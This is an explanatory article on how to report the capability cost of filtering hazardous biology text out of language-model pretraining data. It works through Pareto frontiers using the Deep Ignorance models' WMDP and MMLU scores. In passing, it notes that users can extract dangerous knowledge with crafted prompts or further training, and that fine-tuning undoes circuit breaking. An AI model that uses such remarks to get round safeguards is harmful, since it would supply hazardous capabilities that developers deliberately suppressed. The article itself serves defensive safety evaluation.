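# Reporting the capability cost of safety-motivated pretraining data filtering as a Pareto frontier

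## How a safety filter works and why it can cost capability

Pretraining data filtering removes text from the data on which developers first train a language model, so that the model never learns what the text contains. A safety filter is the procedure that picks out the text to remove when the aim is a safer model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some filters are crude, such as the one described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which removes sexual content and personal data but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later. Others target technical knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

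A safety filter also removes useful text, which may weaken capabilities it was not meant to affect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities, but lists filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties. Comparing two filters therefore requires comparing both the hazard removed and the capability lost, but published studies do not report these in the same way.

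### Pretraining and the filter

In pretraining, a model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). It gains knowledge and skill as by-products of getting better at prediction. There is too much text for people to read it all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion of which came from about 410 million documents.

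Developers usually add safety measures after pretraining, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, though, and users can extract it with a carefully built prompt or a little further training. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. Filtering the pretraining data is appealing because it can prevent the model from learning the capability at all.

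An ordinary filter works on whole documents. A classifier, often a small language model trained on examples labeled harmful or harmless, scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen number, the filter threshold. A lower threshold makes the filter stricter because more documents score above it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built their filter this way and varied the threshold to get different balances of safety and usefulness.

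O'Brien and colleagues run a less compute-intensive check before the classifier. It keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, and only the rest go to the classifier. The combined filter removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of training with the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, on a scale that ends at 1, and about 2% with the threshold at 0.5.

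### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how well a filter sorts documents. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are hazardous, and a filter flags 100 documents, including 45 of the hazardous ones. Its recall is 45/50, or 90%, and its precision is 45/100, or 45%. The filter therefore removes 55 harmless documents along with the 45 hazardous ones.

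Moving the threshold improves one number and worsens the other. The middle row below is the filter just described, and the other two rows are invented to show the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Flagged | Hazardous caught | Harmless removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 60% |
| Middle | 100 | 45 | 55 | 45% | 90% |
| Strict | 300 | 49 | 251 | 16% | 98% |

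Making the filter stricter cannot lower recall, because the filter still flags everything it flagged before. Precision usually falls, because the looser settings already flagged the clearest cases. Moving from the middle row to the strict row removes four more hazardous documents and 196 more harmless ones.

Precision also depends on how rare the hazardous text is. Suppose the middle filter processes 10,000 documents, still only 50 of them hazardous, with the same error rates. It still catches 45 but now flags about 576 harmless documents, so precision drops from 45% to about 7%. Precision on a labeled test set may therefore be a poor guide to precision on web text. The term list of O'Brien and colleagues, used alone, had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a test set in which roughly a third of the documents were hazardous. They did not measure recall or precision on the training data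 because labeling enough of it was too hard, but they consider it clear that their filters often flag harmless text.

### Why a benchmark trains models in pairs

Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts documents, but the filter's effect on the trained model is what ultimately matters. Some documents affect what a model learns far more than others, so the only direct way to measure that effect is to train a model on the documents the filter keeps.

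Testing a single filtered model can't show how much the filter reduced capability. If the model does badly on a biology exam, the filter may be responsible, or the model may be too small or trained too briefly. A benchmark therefore uses a fixed recipe: it trains one model on the unfiltered data and others on filtered versions, with the same model design, training procedure and amount of computing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, the research group's plain-language account of the study by O'Brien and colleagues, explains that when everything except the data is identical, a difference between the models is an effect of the filtering.

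Filtering makes a dataset smaller, and two studies handled this differently. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger initial pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered model for slightly more than one pass through its data, until it had processed as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Drawing on a larger pool hides any harm from having less text, while repeating data leaves that harm in the result. A fixed recipe has to specify which method to use.

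Repeating training at every filter threshold is also expensive. One run by O'Brien and colleagues took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and few research groups can afford a series of them.

### What the filter should remove and what it should leave

Rathi and Radford divide a model's capabilities into the forget domain, which is the knowledge a filter is meant to keep out of the model, and the retain domain, which is all the knowledge and skill the model is meant to keep. The adjacent domain is the part of the retain domain that is close in subject to the forget domain, as general biology is to biological weapons. It is worth measuring separately because a filter that removes too much will probably reduce capability there before it affects history or law.

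The forget domain in a filtering experiment does not have to be dangerous. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in, with biology as the adjacent domain. Developers would not want to remove medical knowledge from a real model, but the experiment has the same structure as one that filters out dangerous knowledge.

### Causes of collateral removal

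Collateral removal is the loss of useful text to a safety filter and the resulting loss of capability. The most obvious cause is filtering mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues published random samples of the documents their filter removed. Alongside biomedical papers, the samples include a news item on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. They judge that most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, were probably removed by mistake. Better classifiers should reduce these errors.

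A filter can also remove useful text when it correctly flags a document. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier scores a long document in chunks, and one chunk above the threshold is enough to remove the whole document, so a long immunology review could be lost because of one passage. Rathi and Radford also point to cases where the unwanted text is a small part of a document about something else. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. A document filter would have to delete all the surrounding English to keep that French out, which is the argument for filtering individual tokens instead.

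A more accurate filter cannot prevent capability loss when the same fact has both harmful and benign uses. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) arranges biological knowledge in levels, from textbook biology through expert virology to instructions for a weapon. It proposes removing the middle level because that knowledge leads to the last. But the middle level includes research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapy uses to carry genes into cells. The paper also concedes that removing such knowledge in computer security may hurt defenders as much as attackers. Someone has to decide whether to remove these dual-use facts, and the classifier only carries out that decision. If they are removed, the lost capability is a result of the decision, not of classifier errors.

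Filtering also leaves less text to train on. If a filter removes 9% of the text and the recipe fixes the number of training tokens, the model must make about 1.1 passes over what remains, so it trains on some of that text twice. The harm from this much repetition is probably small, but it should grow with stricter filters, and it matters most where text is already scarce.

Removing documents also changes the mix of subjects in the training data. Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed from the last stage of training came from a collection of scientific papers, so filtering alone would have left the model with less scientific text overall, as well as less virology. In one set-up, they kept the share of scientific text about the same by adding documents that the term list had flagged but the classifier had then cleared. Without such a step, a lower biology score could come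 from losing particular facts or from training on less science in general, and the score alone would not show which. Filtering also increases the shares of all other subjects, so it might even raise a score on some unrelated test.

### The tests and how to read them

The usual measure of the forget domain is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public exam on making weapons would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues had experts write questions about the precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous knowledge. The published *WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from trained models, counts 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. A model's result on such a test is its hazard score, and lower is safer. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker,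 but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into something dangerous.

MMLU is the standard test for the retain domain. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and its test set has 14,079 exam questions. Its high-school and college biology questions test the adjacent domain. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of that group because they overlap too much with WMDP.

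Three further tests cover everyday reasoning and language, and results on all of these retain-domain tests are capability scores, where higher is better:

- PIQA, by Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, describes a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk with a water bottle, and offers two ways of doing it.
- LAMBADA, by Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, asks for the last word of a story passage, which people can guess from the whole passage but not from its final sentence.
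- HellaSwag, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, asks which continuation of an everyday scene is the most likely.

WMDP and MMLU use four-way multiple choice. The model receives the question with options A to D, and the letter it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing gets 25%, so a score of 30% means very little knowledge. Chance is 50% on PIQA, which has two options, and close to zero on LAMBADA, which has none. A five-point drop can therefore be a larger loss on one test than on another.

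A model can score above 25% on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, and kept the remaining 868 as a more robust version. They also used cloze scoring, in which the model sees only the question. The experimenter computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, and adjusts for length because a longer answer is less probable just for being longer. The most probable answer after this adjustment counts as the model's choice. Chance is still 25%, but the model can't compare the options.

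Small models often sit at chance on all such exams, filtered or not. Loss is a finer instrument. It measures how badly a model predicts real text, as the average over N tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better on retain-domain text, but the filter is meant to raise them on forget-domain text. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical papers, biology papers, and papers from unrelated fields.

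### Why the hazard score cannot rank filters

The strictest possible filter removes every document, so its recall is 100%. The resulting model has learned nothing and scores about 25% by guessing on both WMDP (hazard) and MMLU (capability). No filter can be expected to lower the WMDP score further without gaming the benchmark. Ranking filters by hazard score would put this one first, while ranking by capability score would favor using no filter. Every filter worth using lies between these extremes, so a benchmark has to report both scores. It can combine them into a single number, which requires deciding how much capability a given reduction in hazard is worth, or it can report them as a pair and show which filters no other filter beats on both.

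## Dominance and the Pareto frontier in the Deep Ignorance results

A benchmark that reports hazard and capability as a pair doesn't rank its results. A reader can still reject some results, because another filter left the model both safer and more capable. The better result is said to dominate the worse one. The results that no other result dominates form the Pareto frontier.

The *Deep Ignorance* models are the most fully documented set for trying these ideas. O'Brien and colleagues changed only the training data between models and published each model's scores on two hazard tests and four capability tests. The frontier takes a few minutes to work out by hand, and it depends heavily on which of the six scores are included.

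### Definitions

Write h(a) for the hazard score of result a, and c(a) for its capability score. Result a dominates result b if

h(a) ≤ h(b) and c(a) ≥ c(b), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

The Pareto frontier of a set of results S contains every result in S that no other result in S dominates:

F(S) = {a ∈ S : no b ∈ S dominates a}

The definition extends to any number of measures. Result a then dominates b if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

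Suppose filter A leaves a model with a hazard score of 30 and a capability score of 55, filter B gives 32 and 53, and filter C gives 34 and 58. A dominates B because it is safer and more capable. C is more capable than A and B but less safe, so it neither dominates them nor is dominated by them. The frontier is therefore A and C, and choosing between them means deciding whether four points of hazard matter more than three points of capability.

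Rejecting B requires no such decision, because someone who cares mostly about safety and someone who cares mostly about capability would both choose A over B. If a dominates b and b dominates c, then a dominates c, so in a finite set every result off the frontier is dominated by at least one result on it. Anyone who wants less hazard and more capability can therefore find their best choice on the frontier, whatever weight they give to each.

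Dominance uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of ten. Rescaling a single score, for instance to correct it for guessing, can't change the frontier if it preserves the order. Rescaling the parts of an average can change the frontier, because the new average may rank the results differently.

### How the models differ

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. Each model first trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a collection of English web pages. A final stage, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens, of which half were fresh web pages, about 30% were academic text and about 20% were examples of following instructions. O'Brien and colleagues put more science than usual into this mix because they wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP. A filter can't show much effect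 on a model that would have known little anyway. The unfiltered model scored 52.79% on the full biology part of WMDP.

The filters combine two tools, one of which is a blocklist of technical terms. To build it, O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.3 70B extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous topics and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labeled biology papers were in hazardous papers. A random sample of the list includes "filoviruses" and "virological surveillance", but also "bioinformatics" and "T4 DNA ligase", a routine laboratory enzyme.

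The other tool is a classifier, a version of the small language model ModernBERT-Large fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents. These included hazardous and ordinary biology papers, the same kinds of papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, and web pages that Llama labeled. The classifier can clear documents that the blocklist has flagged, but it can't flag any that the blocklist missed.

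They used these tools at three strengths:

- The strong filter is the blocklist alone. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage, roughly 35 million of them, and 9.36% in the final stage.
- The weak filter sends flagged documents to the classifier, with a threshold of 0.0105. It removed 4.96% of the final-stage documents.
- The extra-weak filter raises the classifier's threshold to 0.5. It removed 0.94% of the main-stage documents and 2.02% of the final-stage documents.

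Each stage can have its own filter, so "strong/weak" below means the strong filter in the main stage and the weak one in the final stage. The paper's headline "Strong Filter" model is strong/strong, but its headline "Weak Filter" model is strong/weak, as O'Brien and colleagues note in their index of released models. The model with the weak filter in both stages appears only in an appendix.

Even the most compute-intensive of these pipelines added only 0.83% to training compute, so the drawback worth measuring is any loss in the models' capability.

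### The scores

The paper reports results for the unfiltered model and four filtered variants. EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* includes the same results and adds those for the extra-weak variant. All figures are percentages of correct answers. The two hazard tests are the robust multiple-choice version of the WMDP biology test and a cloze-scored version with 1,076 questions. The averages give each test equal weight.

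| Filter (main/final stage) | Multiple choice | Cloze | Hazard average | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | MMLU | PIQA | Capability average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 39.66 | 55.75 | 47.08 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 56.05 |
| Extra-weak/extra-weak | 38.02 | 29.37 | 33.70 | 55.29 | 46.85 | 44.13 | 77.04 | 55.83 |
| Weak/strong | 36.75 | 25.19 | 30.97 | 55.67 | 48.86 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 56.22 |
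| Weak/weak | 35.25 | 25.74 | 30.50 | 55.41 | 51.81 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 57.37 |
| Strong/weak | 33.99 | 26.77 | 30.38 | 55.78 | 54.05 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 57.88 |
| Strong/strong | 35.37 | 24.44 | 29.90 | 55.90 | 47.29 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 55.53 |

Every filter lowered both hazard scores by several points, but the filtered models differ much less from one another. Strong/strong and weak/weak, for example, differ by one question on the multiple-choice test (307 right answers against 306).

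### What O'Brien and colleagues concluded about capability

Deep Ignorance concludes that filtering did almost no harm to capabilities. The abstract reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", and the main text finds no apparent net loss outside biology. The appendix adds that the blocklist alone gives the lowest hazard but reduces the capability average slightly, by less than one percentage point. In their plain-language post, O'Brien and colleagues call strong/weak the most effective set-up and acknowledge slight MMLU losses for strong/strong. They were surprised that removing so much text did so little harm, and the result persuaded them that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

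The table supports the verdict best for strong/weak. That model's largest loss on any capability test is 0.10 points, on MMLU. The other filtered variants lost between 0.79 and 1.76 points on MMLU, with strong/strong losing 1.71. MMLU is the only one of the four tests on which every filtered model scored below the unfiltered one. These losses don't show in the averages because gains on other tests offset them.

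O'Brien and colleagues measured the adjacent domain by scoring MMLU's high-school and college biology questions separately from the 53 subjects further from the filter's target. Their chart shows small differences between the filtered and unfiltered models, and they describe the effects on general capability as minor. But the biology scores appear only as bars in that chart. Neither the full results table nor EleutherAI's page has a column for them, so readers can't plot the adjacent domain on a frontier from the published numbers. The overall MMLU score is a poor substitute because the two biology subjects are a small part of a 57-subject test. If all subjects counted equally, a ten-point loss in both would lower the total by about a third of a point.

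O'Brien and colleagues also list reasons for caution. They tested only one model size, without training it to follow instructions, and only one forget domain. Their models are weaker than others of similar size, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scores 72.43% on the full WMDP biology test. They also warn that removing so much data may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. Any frontier drawn from these scores can therefore include only the losses that the tests detected.

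### The frontier on the two averages

The quickest way to find a two-measure frontier by hand is to sort the results from lowest hazard to highest and read down the list. A result belongs on the frontier if its capability beats that of every result above it. Otherwise some safer result is at least as capable and dominates it. (Exact ties in hazard need a separate check, but there are none here.)

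| Filter | Hazard average | Capability average | Best capability above it | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong/strong | 29.90 | 55.53 | none | Yes |
| Strong/weak | 30.38 | 57.88 | 55.53 | Yes |
| Weak/weak | 30.50 | 57.37 | 57.88 | No |
| Weak/strong | 30.97 | 56.22 | 57.88 | No |
| Extra-weak/extra-weak | 33.70 | 55.83 | 57.88 | No |
| Unfiltered | 39.66 | 56.05 | 57.88 | No |

Only strong/strong and strong/weak are on the Pareto frontier. Strong/strong scores 0.48 points lower than strong/weak on hazard, but also 2.35 points lower on capability. Strong/weak dominates the other four models, although its hazard score is only 0.12 points lower than that of weak/weak.

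On the paper's two averages, strong/weak is better than both weak/weak and weak/strong, so no way of balancing lower hazard against general knowledge would favor either of those. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless conclude in the appendix that all their filtering combinations have strengths and that the best choice depends on how a developer strikes that balance. On these averages, that is true of only two combinations, so their conclusion needs more than two measures to hold.

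More surprisingly, the strong/weak, weak/weak and weak/strong models all dominate the unfiltered model, so on these measures a developer could have a model that is both safer and more capable. Filtering would then cause no capability loss to report. It is worth finding out where the extra capability comes from before accepting that conclusion.

### How LAMBADA drives the capability average

Strong/weak scores 1.83 points higher than the unfiltered model on the capability average. LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a story passage, accounts for 1.74 of those points. PIQA adds 0.11 and HellaSwag about 0.01, while MMLU subtracts 0.03. LAMBADA also accounts for 1.69 points of the 2.35-point gap between strong/weak and strong/strong.

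An equal-weight average gives the most influence to the test whose scores vary most. LAMBADA scores range from 46.85 to 54.05 across the six models, a spread of 7.20 points, compared with 2.62 on PIQA, 1.76 on MMLU and 0.61 on HellaSwag. A filter that gained seven points on LAMBADA could lose several points on MMLU and still raise the average.

There is good reason to doubt that the large spread in LAMBADA scores reflects real differences in how well the models understand text. EleutherAI's page also reports scores for the unfiltered model before its final training stage, when it scored 63.03 on LAMBADA. The final stage lowered that score by almost 16 points without any filtering, while raising MMLU from 42.80 to 44.92. The capability average fell from 60.24 to 56.05 and the hazard average rose from 37.16 to 39.66, so the unfinished model dominates the finished one. The LAMBADA drop more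 likely reflects the benchmark's sensitivity to the kind of text a model was trained on last than a loss of capability caused by 50 billion tokens of carefully chosen text.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues gave two finished models extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, to check that low WMDP scores reflected ignorance rather than unfamiliarity with the format. MMLU fell for both models, but LAMBADA rose by 9.71 points for the unfiltered model and by 7.63 for strong/weak. (The unfiltered model started at 51.87 in this experiment, compared with 47.08 in the main results.) Training on exam questions can hardly have made the models that much better at following stories. Since extra training like this moves LAMBADA further than any of the filters did, a seven-point gain after filtering is weak evidence that the filter preserved or improved anything.

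The gain could come from the documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to replace the filtered ones in strong/weak's final stage. The two models with the weak filter in the final stage have the highest LAMBADA scores, and those with the strong filter in that stage are within two points of the unfiltered model. These scores aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from ordinary variation between training runs.

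Leaving LAMBADA out shrinks the differences. The average of the other three tests ranges from 58.28 for strong/strong to 59.22 for weak/weak, with the unfiltered model at 59.04 and strong/weak at 59.16. Weak/weak joins the frontier. Strong/weak still dominates the unfiltered model, but its lead in capability falls from 1.83 points to 0.12. This suggests that strong/weak filtering did no measurable harm on these tests, but not that it made the model more capable.

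### Changing the measures

Using a single test as the capability score changes the frontier again. With MMLU alone, the unfiltered model returns to the frontier because it has the highest score, 44.92. It leads strong/weak by only 0.10 points, or about 14 of the test's 14,079 questions, and its hazard average is more than nine points worse. A developer might reasonably ignore a lead that small, but a lead of any size prevents dominance. With HellaSwag alone, strong/strong has both the best score and the lowest hazard average, so it dominates all five other models.

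The frontier depends just as much on the choice of hazard score. On the multiple-choice version, strong/weak has the lowest hazard score (33.99) and the highest capability average, so it dominates every other model and is the only one on the frontier. Cloze scoring reverses the order of the filters. Strong/strong then has the lowest hazard score (24.44), followed by weak/strong, weak/weak and strong/weak. The capability average rises at each step, so none of the four dominates another.

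| Hazard score | Capability score | Models on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both | Average of four tests | Strong/strong, strong/weak |
| Average of both | Average without LAMBADA | Strong/strong, strong/weak, weak/weak |
| Average of both | MMLU | Strong/strong, strong/weak, unfiltered |
| Average of both | PIQA | Strong/strong, strong/weak, weak/weak |
| Average of both | LAMBADA | Strong/strong, strong/weak |
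| Average of both | HellaSwag | Strong/strong |
| Multiple choice | Average of four tests | Strong/weak |
| Multiple choice | MMLU | Strong/weak, unfiltered |
| Cloze | Average of four tests | Strong/strong, weak/strong, weak/weak, strong/weak |
| Cloze | MMLU | Strong/strong, weak/weak, strong/weak, unfiltered |

Strong/weak is on nine of these ten frontiers, which is a better reason to recommend it than its place on any one of them. Whether strong/strong is on the frontier depends more on the measure. It answered 12 more multiple-choice hazard questions correctly than strong/weak, but 25 fewer cloze questions. Its average hazard accuracy across the two formats is half a point lower than strong/weak's, which keeps it on the frontier of the two averages.

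Differences between the lowest cloze scores may also not reflect differences in knowledge. Guessing gets 25%, and strong/strong scored 24.44%. A score below chance doesn't indicate less knowledge than a score at chance, so the eight-question gap between strong/strong and weak/strong is probably weak evidence about which filter removed more knowledge. Both are on the cloze frontier only because the dominance comparison counts that gap as a real difference.

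Keeping all six tests separate would avoid the need to choose among measures, but it would put all six models on the frontier. The unfiltered model has the best MMLU score and weak/weak the best PIQA score. Strong/weak leads on LAMBADA and the multiple-choice hazard test, and strong/strong leads on HellaSwag and cloze. Weak/strong leads on nothing, but no other model does at least as well on every test. Strong/weak beats the extra-weak variant on five of the six tests but doesn't dominate it, because it trails by 0.16 points on PIQA. The appendix's statement that every combination has strengths is correct in this setting, but it no longer helps anyone choose a model.

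That outcome is typical. Leaving aside exact ties, adding a measure can bring results back onto the frontier but can't take any off, because a result that didn't dominate another on the old measures still won't with one more. With enough measures, nearly every result will be best on one of them or narrowly escape being dominated. Benchmark organizers therefore have to settle on a few measures, and should do so before seeing the results so that they can't pick ones that favor a particular filter.

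### Changing the entrants

Conversely, adding a new result can remove old ones from the frontier. EleutherAI lists scores for nine more models in the same suite. Three did not go through the final training stage. The other six underwent circuit breaking after training, which scrambles a model's internal processing when it meets hazardous material. Four of those six are filtered models, and some of the six combine circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist disturbances to its internal processing meant to bring out the unwanted behavior.

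One of these newcomers is enough to change the picture. The unfiltered model with both treatments has a hazard average of 25.93 and a capability average of 56.43. It dominates strong/strong on both counts, along with weak/strong, the extra-weak variant and the plain unfiltered model. Strong/weak stays on the frontier until strong/weak with both treatments enters, at 26.92 and 58.00. With all 15 models in the comparison, none of the original six is left:

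| Model on the frontier of all 15 | Hazard average | Capability average |
|---|---|---|
| Strong/strong with circuit breaking | 25.56 | 52.60 |
| Strong/strong with both treatments | 25.87 | 56.60 |
| Strong/weak with both treatments | 26.92 | 58.00 |
| Weak filter, main stage only | 29.12 | 58.98 |
| Strong filter, main stage only | 29.47 | 60.02 |
| Unfiltered, main stage only | 37.16 | 60.24 |

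The strong/strong filter's scores are the same as before; only the set of alternatives has changed. Whether the circuit-breaking models belong in that set depends on what a reader wants to know. A developer deciding how to make a model safer should consider circuit breaking alongside filtering. But these hazard scores were measured before any tampering, and further training undoes circuit breaking much more easily than filtering, so a frontier of scores measured after such training could look very different.

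A benchmark of filters with a fixed recipe would exclude most of the added models, because circuit breaking isn't a filter and the models that stopped early trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 550 billion. The three models that stopped early can still be compared fairly with one another, and all three are on the Pareto frontier of that comparison. The unfiltered model has the highest capability average, with the strong filter 0.22 points lower and the weak filter 1.26 points lower. Filtering therefore slightly reduces capability at this stage, whereas after the final stage it appeared to increase it. Oddly, the weak filter removes only part of what the strong one removes, yet its model did worse on all four capability tests and had a slightly lower hazard average. Differences of this size between single training runs may be partly chance.

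Leaving out a filter can also change the frontier. If O'Brien and colleagues had never trained strong/weak, weak/weak would have been on the frontier of the two averages and looked like one of the best available filters. Because each training run is expensive, a published frontier usually reflects only a handful of settings. A filter is on the frontier because no tested setting was better, but an untested one could be.

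A filter can be on the Pareto frontier and still be useless. If a filter removed every document, its model would have to guess, and its hazard and capability averages would both be about 25. No model in the suite has a hazard average below 25.56, so this model would be on the frontier. A benchmark can exclude such entries by setting a minimum capability score.

Results off the frontier can also be worth publishing. The paper left out the extra-weak filter's scores, and adding them doesn't change the frontier of the two averages, because strong/weak dominates that filter. But the extra-weak filter reduced hazard by 5.96 points, compared with 9.76 for strong/strong, while removing less than 1% of the main-stage documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter removed. Anyone designing the next filter would want to know that removing so little text achieved most of the reduction, and a list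 of only the frontier results would omit this.

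## Which capability tasks reveal what a filter removed by mistake

The capability average for the Deep Ignorance models combines tests of story endings, everyday scenes and practical know-how with exam questions in 57 subjects. Only the exam questions cover biology, the subject where a filter against biological weapons is most likely to do damage. In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues say they want to preserve scientific knowledge as well as general ability, but a filter could remove much scientific knowledge without changing this average much.

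### How much of a biology loss reaches the average

MMLU has 310 test questions on high-school biology and 144 on college biology, which together make up 3.2% of its 14,079 questions. If a filter lowers accuracy on the biology questions by ten points and changes nothing else, overall MMLU accuracy falls by 0.32 points. Averaging MMLU with three other tests reduces the drop to 0.08 points.

| Change | Biology questions | Overall MMLU | Four-test average |
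|---|---|---|---|
| Biology falls by ten points | 10 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Biology falls from 50% to guessing | 25 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| LAMBADA rises from the unfiltered model's score to strong/weak's | 0 | 0 | 1.74 |

If a filter removed all of the middle-row model's knowledge of benign biology, the average would drop by about a ninth of what LAMBADA alone added for strong/weak.

The strong/strong model scored 1.71 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered model, which is about 241 fewer correct answers. If the unfiltered model got half the biology questions right, forgetting all its biology would account for only about 114 of these. More than half of the loss would then have to come from other subjects, because of either the filter or chance differences between training runs.

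O'Brien and colleagues partly avoided this dilution by scoring the two biology subjects separately. But the 53 subjects they treat as remote include anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine, which together have 845 questions. The filter probably removed a fair amount of medical text, because the published sample of their term list contains "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), "immunosuppressive therapies" and the HIV drug elvitegravir. If scores in all four medical subjects fell by ten points, the score for the 53-subject group would fall by only about 0.6 points.

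### What makes a task sensitive

A task can reveal what a filter removed by mistake only if it draws on text similar to what the filter removes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia with and without its biology articles, which held 3.7% of the tokens. Both models trained for the same number of steps. Removing biology raised the loss on held-out articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment. The filtered model did better on culture, geography and history because more of its training was on those subjects. A benchmark covering only those three subjects would therefore have shown filtering as an improvement.

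The unfiltered model also has to do well on the task, because a filter can't remove knowledge the model never learned. On a test with four options, a model that scores 30% is only five points above chance. If filtering removed a fifth of what that model knew, its score would fall by one point. A model that scores 70% would lose nine points from the same proportional loss.

Maiwald and colleagues found this pattern in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared the damage across virus families. In their two largest models, the filter tended to do more damage to the families the unfiltered model predicted best, with a correlation of about 0.5. Retroviruses, the best-predicted family, accounted for roughly 77.5% of the total damage in the largest model. This damage was to the forget domain, but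 the same should hold for knowledge that a filter removes by mistake.

A task needs enough questions to distinguish a real loss from chance variation. Each question in MMLU's college biology test is worth 0.7 percentage points, and the computer security test has only 100 questions. The task also must not test the knowledge the filter is meant to remove, because a successful filter would then lower the score.

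The filter's developers should also not have used the task, or the text behind it, to build the filter. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on documents written by a language model. The harmless documents were answers to MMLU chemistry and biology questions, and the same MMLU subjects were then the main test of whether filtering had harmed the model's capabilities. A classifier that reliably keeps this material might still remove other useful chemistry.

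Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filter's classifier on 59,041 general-biology papers as examples of text to keep. The papers came from a collection of 66,360 that Li and colleagues assembled for WMDP. A test written from those papers would bias the results in this filter's favor, though the collection would otherwise be an obvious source of new questions.

### Starting from the removed documents

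A sample of the removed documents is probably the best guide to what the tests should cover. Besides the obvious mistakes, such as the report on oil prices, the samples that O'Brien and colleagues published include:

- an abstract on whether infections cause Crohn's disease
- a report on how immune cells attack transplanted airways in mice
- an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics
- a question about an artifact in single-cell RNA sequencing, a standard laboratory method

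Tests of immunology or sequencing methods would measure the damage from these removals more directly than a high-school exam would, although some reviewers might defend one or two of the removals.

One less expected removal in the samples was a set of English-to-French translation exercises that included a sentence about drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that translation tasks may be a common source of mistakes, because their classifier was trained only on English. Translation has nothing to do with biological weapons, and none of their four capability tests covers it. A filter's mistakes can therefore cluster wherever its classifier is unreliable, as well as in subjects close to the one it targets.

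Benchmark organizers could do this routinely by running every entrant's filter over documents that no model trains on and having reviewers pick out the harmless ones among those flagged. They would pool these into one test set for every model, including documents that only a competitor's filter flagged. Each model's loss on this set would then show how much the filters' mistakes had hurt it.

Publishing such a set could be awkward. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the removed documents out of caution. Organizers could reasonably publish the harmless documents and keep the rest private.

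### Where the forget domain ends

Reviewers will disagree about which documents are harmless, and the same is true of exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues left two MMLU subjects, virology (166 questions) and medical genetics (100 questions), out of both their benign biology score and their 53-subject group. Those 266 questions count only toward the overall MMLU score in the appendix, where a ten-point fall in both subjects would lower the score by 0.19 points.

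Rathi and Radford drew the line elsewhere. Their forget domain was medicine, so they put virology and medical genetics on the hazard side, together with anatomy, clinical knowledge and the two medicine exams. Chen and colleagues counted MMLU's biology as a harmless capability. The same fall in virology would therefore look quite different depending on how a benchmark classified the subject:

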